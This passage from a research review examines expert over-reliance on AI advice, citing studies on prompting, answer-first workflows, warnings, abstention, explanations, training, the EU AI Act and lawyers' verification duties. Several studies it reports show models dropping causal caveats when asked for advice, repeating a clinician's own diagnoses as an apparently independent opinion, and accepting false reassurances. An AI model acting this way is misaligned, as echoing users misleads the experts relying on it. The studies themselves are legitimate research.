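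Asking a model for rival answers changes what it writes. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4, 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One prompt asked directly for a diagnosis, and another told the model to test the evidence for and against each candidate, then defend or revise its view. The second prompt produced about a third more reasoning that compared diagnoses. In one such answer, the model started with a scarring lung disease at 60%, then noted nodules and swollen lymph nodes that didn't fit and switched to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, at 65%.

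The extra comparison gives a physician more to consider, and it may reopen a search that a single confident answer would have ended. But Patel measured the structure of the reasoning, not whether it led to the right diagnosis more often. The models also reasoned no more consistently across similar cases, so a physician who finds persuasive objections in one answer can't assume that the next patient's answer will contain the same ones.

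Asking a model to look for faults before it judges work can also reduce its overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated the chance that finished software work was correct. Telling them to search for bugs first reduced the typical gap between their stated confidence and the actual success rate from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but more than doubled the cost.

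However, the GPT model remained poor at telling good work from bad. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.55 with or without the instruction, while Claude improved from 0.55 to 0.64. Much of the benefit came from lower confidence overall. An expert who asks for criticism will nearly always get some, so she still has to decide which objections are serious.

### When a request for advice removes the caveats

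An expert can give a model every fact and still not get an important warning because of how she asks for help. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on six short business cases, each describing a pattern that might not be cause and effect. In one case, a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after adopting generative AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific problem like this.

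Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of replies were cautious when the prompt asked for an academic examination of the data, but only 7% to 18% were when it asked for management advice based on the same data. A follow-up message asking the model to reconsider the judgment in terms of cause and effect raised that share to between 73% and 100%.

The exact request seemed to matter. Five of the advice prompts asked for a recommendation or help justifying one, and only one of the 200 replies to them was cautious. The sixth asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of its 40 replies were cautious. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and the sixth prompt also concerned a different case. Still, experts can easily try asking an open question.

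The large gap between academic and advisory prompts is less surprising given that the academic prompt explicitly told the models to consider causal relationships. The study therefore partly compares asking for causal scrutiny with not asking for it. Caution was also the right response in all six cases. Because no case had strong evidence for a cause, the study can't show whether the follow-up message restored the models' judgment or just made them express doubts because they were asked to. The prompts were all in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every reply, including its own.

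A more basic limit of the follow-up message as a remedy for knowledge displacement is that the user must remember a problem before asking about it. If the model's fluent plan has made a manager forget that correlation may mislead her about cause and effect, she won't send the message. A standing instruction could help, but only with problems that someone foresaw.

### Answering before the model does

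In an answer-first workflow, experts give their own answer before seeing a suggestion. This is meant to make them use their knowledge before the suggestion can displace it. Researchers who study AI advice usually cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) for this idea, although that paper cites earlier experiments that used the same order. The paper calls it a "cognitive forcing function", meaning a step that makes people think at the moment of decision.

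In one study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

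When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs reversed a little less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the AI's mistakes. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

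Forcing did not improve overall accuracy (57% against 56%). Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so by a rough calculation it must have fallen about 5 points on the rest. Forcing had replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. Participants also handled the AI's mistakes best in the designs they liked and trusted least, so experts may be slow to adopt such a workflow voluntarily.

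Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or the language model answers first. Their 70 American clinicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 with detailed built-in instructions to analyse the case independently, then compare its conclusions with the clinician's and criticise both. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the model's answer before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

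| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' own answers, with conventional resources | 75% |
| Model's opinion after the clinician's | 82% |
| Model's opinion before the clinician's | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). Answering first therefore brought no advantage in this trial. This is unsurprising because the model outscored the clinicians by 12 points, so anything that made them more independent would also have made them reject good advice. After clinicians in the answer-first group saw the model's opinion, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order better protects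 clinicians when the model is wrong.

The trial also showed that the clinician's answer can influence the model's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The model's supposedly independent list contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses for the same case 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the model had been told to finish its own analysis before considering the clinician's.

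A clinician who includes her own diagnoses in a prompt and finds them all on the model's list may take this as confirmation from a second opinion, when the model has partly repeated her views. Telling the model to ignore her diagnoses doesn't remove them from the prompt, so they can still influence the output. She can avoid this by writing them down where the model can't access them, asking for the model's opinion, and pasting hers in only when she wants criticism. Introducing her diagnoses as a specialist's opinion may increase their influence, since *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to human experts than to other models.

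### When the model does the checking

Experts also ask models to check things, and often attach a document that contains reassurances. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) examined how models treat such reassurances when auditing code for security flaws. Each piece of code came with notes from an analysis program. The researchers replaced some notes with a false assurance that a safety check was present, and others with a false alarm that one was missing. Reading the code was enough to refute either.

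DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms about repaired code raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed the notes in 80% of cases with false alarms but only 28% of cases with false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances also swayed verdicts more than false alarms did, on average.

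During the audit, the model mostly accepted the false assurances without checking them. But when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of them, almost the same share as for false alarms. A physician could run into the same problem if she pastes in a referral letter stating that a colleague has reviewed the patient's medicines, then asks whether a prescription is safe. This extrapolates from code to medicine, but she could easily guard against the problem by giving the model the medication list without the reassurance.

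Better wording did not reliably solve the problem. In the first test, presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised the detection of flawed code from 64% to 82%. On new code, the gain was only 7 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers had picked the best of several wordings using the same examples on which they measured the initial gain, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Much everyday advice about prompts probably has the same weakness, since people remember the wording that worked on the case they were working on.

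Moving the check into a separate request, then showing the model which claims had failed, worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on unseen code. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

Asking a model to recheck its answer without giving it new information is less promising. Liu and Gao cite research in which models generally failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. When they asked the model to revisit its verdicts in their own pilot, the number of correctly judged pairs fell from 11 to 9 out of 30. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberate prompting did not prevent unreliable answers from seven models, though disagreement between answers helped to detect them. An expert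 can therefore treat conflicting answers to a repeated question as a warning, but matching answers are much weaker evidence of reliability.

Asking for sources gives an expert something outside the model to check, but a source that appears to support a wrong answer may make that answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a model. Their reliance on both right and wrong answers varied with whether they thought a cited source supported the answer.

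### Better answers and better judgment

Few trials vary the prompt and measure an expert's decision. The farm trial varied a prompt, but the prompt consisted of instructions hidden from the analysts. The trial shows that prompts can influence experts, but not that experts can protect themselves by writing better prompts.

The closest test of that idea is the 2023 consulting experiment. On the business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, consultants given GPT-4 and a brief prompting overview did worse than those given GPT-4 alone. The experiment tested only one overview and one old model, so it can't show whether good prompting helps, but the result counts against the claim that it prevents over-reliance.

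Everett and colleagues offer some evidence for structured prompts. Their clinicians gained 7 to 10 points from the specially instructed GPT-4, while physicians in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial gained only about 2 from the ordinary version, on the same cases and from nearly the same starting score. The newer system also had clinicians paste in the whole case, so the model received every fact in it. But this comparison is between two separate trials, a year apart. About a third of the earlier group had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later group, and the later group also watched a live demonstration. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to the ordinary or the structured version.

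Even that test might not show better judgment. If a prompt halves the model's mistakes, experts who accept every suggestion will make half as many mistakes without thinking any harder. Patients would be better off, but the experts would be no better at catching the remaining errors. Similarly, an analyst who asks for three rival methods may weigh the objections to each, or she may choose whichever one the model described most favourably.

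Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning experts a simple or a structured prompt and planting the same mistake in both sets of answers. The expert would need to be able to recognise the mistake, but the prompt must not expose it. An example is a column of costs that leaves out hospital stays. If experts with the structured prompt caught the mistake more often, the prompt would have improved their judgment. If they caught it no more often, any benefit in ordinary use would come from the model's better answers.

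## Checks outside the prompt: displays, training and rules

A careful prompt helps only if the expert remembers to write one. Software makers, employers and lawmakers have therefore added safeguards that don't depend on how she words her question, such as on-screen warnings, staff training and legal duties to review.

### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Bo and colleagues tested three changes to how a model's advice appears on screen. Their 400 participants, recruited online in the United States, answered the two law-school logic questions described earlier and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They did each task before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o.

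One group saw a plain recommendation with an explanation. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer telling them to verify the information because the model might not know their full situation. A third saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, in red for probabilities below about 37% and in pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The last group got hints that supported an answer without stating it or, for the jars, left out the final step of the calculation.

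The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Hints only | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three designs reduced over-reliance, but people who saw highlighting or hints also rejected more good advice. Suppose an expert and a model disagree 100 times and the model is right 90 times. At these rates, highlighting would stop her from accepting about two wrong answers but lead her to reject about 13 right ones. It would prevent more errors than it caused only if the model were wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements. For hints, the threshold is about 30%.

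These break-even points are rough, because the drops in how often people followed right advice could be due to chance. They also count both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. A model that is usually right can still be wrong in a large share of disagreements, because an expert will agree with many of its right answers. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, the model was right 85% of the time but wrong in 10 of the 30 disagreements. Hints would be barely worth using in that case, and highlighting would do more harm than good.

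Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons with the plain version's ratio across the two tasks, so one result below the usual 5% threshold is not strong evidence. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Their participants answered only four questions each, so they had little time to get used to the message.

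None of the designs significantly changed the share of logic questions that people answered correctly in the end. Resisting wrong advice improves a score only when a person's own answer is right, and these participants were right only 36% of the time on their own. An expert has more to gain from the same caution. The ChatGPT-5.1 trial mentioned earlier was designed to test a warning display on physicians, a much better group in which to look for this benefit.

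Hints had a clearer drawback in the jar task. They reduced the share of people who moved at all toward unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but also reduced the share who moved toward helpful advice from 91% to 67%. People given hints also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Bo and colleagues suggest that some ignored the advice because working out the number was too much trouble.

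A more basic problem with highlighting is that a word's probability is not the probability that a claim is true. A model can assign a very high probability to "trimethoprim" as the next word in a plan for an ordinary urinary infection. If the physician hasn't mentioned that the patient takes methotrexate, the most dangerous word in the plan may not be highlighted at all, and highlighting on other words could draw her attention away from it.

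### A model that sometimes declines to answer

A model could also withhold advice that is likely to be poor. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to such a system. The researchers analysed data from 455 online participants who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Half always got advice. The other half were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions.

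Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of those whose AI had sometimes declined to advise them accepted this advice, compared with 38% of those whose AI had always advised them. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. How well people did on their own did not predict their response, so the "experts" in this study are people who are confident in their skills and may or may not know more than the others.

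An AI that sometimes declined to give advice seems to have kept these confident participants from losing patience with it. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With the AI that sometimes declined, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to reduced mental effort, and confident participants did report less of it. But by the researchers' own estimate, reduced effort raised acceptance by about 2 percentage points, out of a difference of 15, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

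The advice in this study always recommended a good option, so the experiment is about reducing under-reliance and can't show whether people would catch a mistake. Confident users might also accept wrong advice more often. If that rate rose in the same proportion as their acceptance of good advice, the system would have to withhold more than about 28% of its errors for them to accept fewer wrong answers than before. The study didn't test whether a real system could do this, because the researchers chose at random which advice to withhold.

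Declining to answer prevents knowledge displacement, because there is no suggestion to displace what the expert knows. But the model has to identify when to decline, and the models described earlier often failed to detect that a case was missing a decisive fact. The bare question about a urinary infection, for example, is easy and gives a model no obvious reason to decline.

### When an explanation helps and when it only persuades

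An explanation could help an expert find the flaw in a wrong answer, or it could just make the answer more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a clear example of the second effect. Its 240 participants, who had experience with used cars but were not dealers, judged whether the prices in German listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

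| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Judged the price correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77% | 65% | 67% |

The extra information made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose because most of the advice was correct, but they still did worse than the model alone. Across all versions, people overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

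Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was no sign of accuracy. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, so their agreement was a weaker reason for confidence than agreement between independent sources. It is more worrying that seeing the verdicts disagree did not make people more careful.

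Access to the underlying evidence looks more promising. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. Participants could use each verdict or say that more research was needed, and they could click to read the two documents on which the system had based its answer.

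Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, a better discrimination between the two than in any version of the logic task. Written explanations did not significantly change this, whether they justified the verdict or described why the system was uncertain. But participants who got written explanations read less of the evidence. They opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those who got none.

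Convenience probably matters a great deal in whether people check sources. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Physicians may therefore check more often when a model displays the relevant paragraph of a guideline than when it only cites the guideline.

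However, every participant had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants could also ask for more research without penalty, while a physician has to find time for it. In early tests, people concentrated on the documents and mostly ignored the AI, perhaps because the evidence was good enough that they didn't need an adviser. The researchers therefore changed the task and added a time limit.

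Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to understand the model. But an expert who only wants to know whether the answer is right can still use an explanation that points her to a fact she can check, even if the model never used that fact. An accurate account of the model's reasoning is little help to her if she can't check any of it.

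One explanation of the trimethoprim plan, "Trimethoprim is a standard choice for uncomplicated urinary infections," is true and makes the plan more convincing. Another, "This plan assumes that she takes no interacting drugs, such as methotrexate," gives the physician something to check against what she knows about the patient. That check takes a few seconds, and in the maze experiments described earlier, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. Explanations like the second are hard to produce reliably, though, because any plan depends on dozens of assumptions and physicians wouldn't read a list of them all.

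### What training can and can't do

The trials of AI-trained physicians described earlier can't show whether teaching experts about automation bias reduces over-reliance, because they had no untrained group. The 2023 consulting experiment did assign training at random, but the training was a short overview of how to write prompts and didn't teach people to catch errors.

To isolate the effect of the physicians' course, researchers would have to assign it at random, then give trained and untrained physicians the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to count the right advice that physicians reject as well as the wrong advice they accept. Otherwise, a course that only made physicians less willing to use the model would look like a success.

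Aviation research comes closer to such a comparison. In a simulator study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some participants training focused on automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, likely because people can learn to check each instruction against the gauges, but nothing prompts them to check when the system gives no instruction. If the same holds for language models, training would help a physician question a drug she sees in a plan more than it would help her notice that something is missing.

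People may learn more from experiencing an automated aid's failure than from hearing about one. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, although not all of it. A course for physicians could similarly plant an error in a case they know well, then show them what they missed. The study is old and used a simulator, and it did not test how long the benefit lasted in daily work.

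### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes awareness of automation bias a legal requirement for some systems. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be supplied in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on the system, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

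The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in a sensitive area such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. Some diagnostic software and systems that grade students would count. A general chatbot that a lawyer or physician chooses to use usually would not, because the classification depends largely on the maker's intended use. Much of the over-reliance described in this report would therefore fall outside Article 14.

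The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. A hospital or school that uses the system is a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to make their staff aware of this bias, because employers control workload and training, which affect it as much as screen design does.

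None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording about automation bias.

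The delay arose partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what "enabling" awareness involves.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. Such a notice would resemble Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, which helped on one of two tasks. Awareness is also a weak goal, because Skitka's students knew their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the article as requiring measures that reduce the bias, because it says human oversight must be effective.

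They also warn that a provider worried about fines might design a system that encourages people to override it. If people then rejected good advice, the harm would fall on deployers and on the people whose cases they decide. The Act names only over-reliance, so a provider has less legal reason to worry about under-reliance.

Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare with the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what staff had learned about the bias or how quickly they had approved each decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly concludes that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether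 oversight is effective.

For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The simulator study from 2000 is a reason for caution about such rules, because its two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss events the system hadn't announced. But those crews worked together, while the Act requires separate checks, which should make it harder for one person to go along with the other.

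### A duty to verify, and the time to do it

Individual lawyers already have a professional duty of competence that applies when they use ordinary chatbots. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that a lawyer who relies on a generative AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could violate this duty. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries of some contracts with the originals, and found them accurate, may not have to read all the remaining contracts herself. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

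That example is sensible, but a small test can miss serious mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in 5% of its summaries. A lawyer who tests it on 20 contracts has about a 36% chance of finding no serious mistakes. If she then relies on it for another 400, she should expect about 20 serious mistakes. Testing it on 60 contracts would reduce the chance of finding none to about 5%, but would take three times as long.

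A duty to review doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out the review. When Peter LoDuca signed a filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal rules already treated a lawyer's signature as a promise that he had made a reasonable inquiry, but he hadn't looked up the cases it cited. The duty let the judge punish him afterwards. It may also deter other lawyers, although nobody knows how many filings with invented cases it has prevented.

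There is some evidence that accountability changes behaviour before a mistake happens. In another simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of commission and omission. Professional duties create a similar expectation of accountability, at least if professionals think someone will ask them to explain their decisions. But if their employer praises speed much more often than it mentions accuracy, they will expect to be judged on speed.

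When time is short, the expert also has to choose what to check. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases. Confirming that a case exists takes one minute, and reading enough to confirm that it supports the argument takes another five. Checking only that the cases exist takes 40 minutes, and doing both checks takes four hours. A lawyer with 90 minutes can confirm that all 40 cases exist and read ten of them. She will catch every invented case and may honestly say that she reviewed the brief, but if the model has misread one real case, there is only a 25% chance that it is among the ten she read.

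Billing affects this choice. Formal Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who charges by the hour to bill her client for the time she spends reviewing a model's draft. If she charges a fixed fee, every hour of review reduces her profit. Hospital physicians face a stricter limit because the next patient is waiting. The Chinese specialists described earlier spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report, and a rule requiring careful review would not have given them more time.

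Besides setting a general rule, an employer can give staff time for review and measure whether they catch errors. Airports measure this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and recording how many the screeners find. A law firm could plant errors in draft briefs and, before filing, remove any that reviewers missed. An exam board could do the same with suggested grades. A hospital would have to use simulated cases, since a planted error that staff missed could harm a patient.

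These tests need a fair number of planted errors to be informative. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 (70%) could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Pooling the results for a whole department would give a more precise estimate and also show whether the catch rate falls when the workload rises. The tests should include correct advice too, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything.
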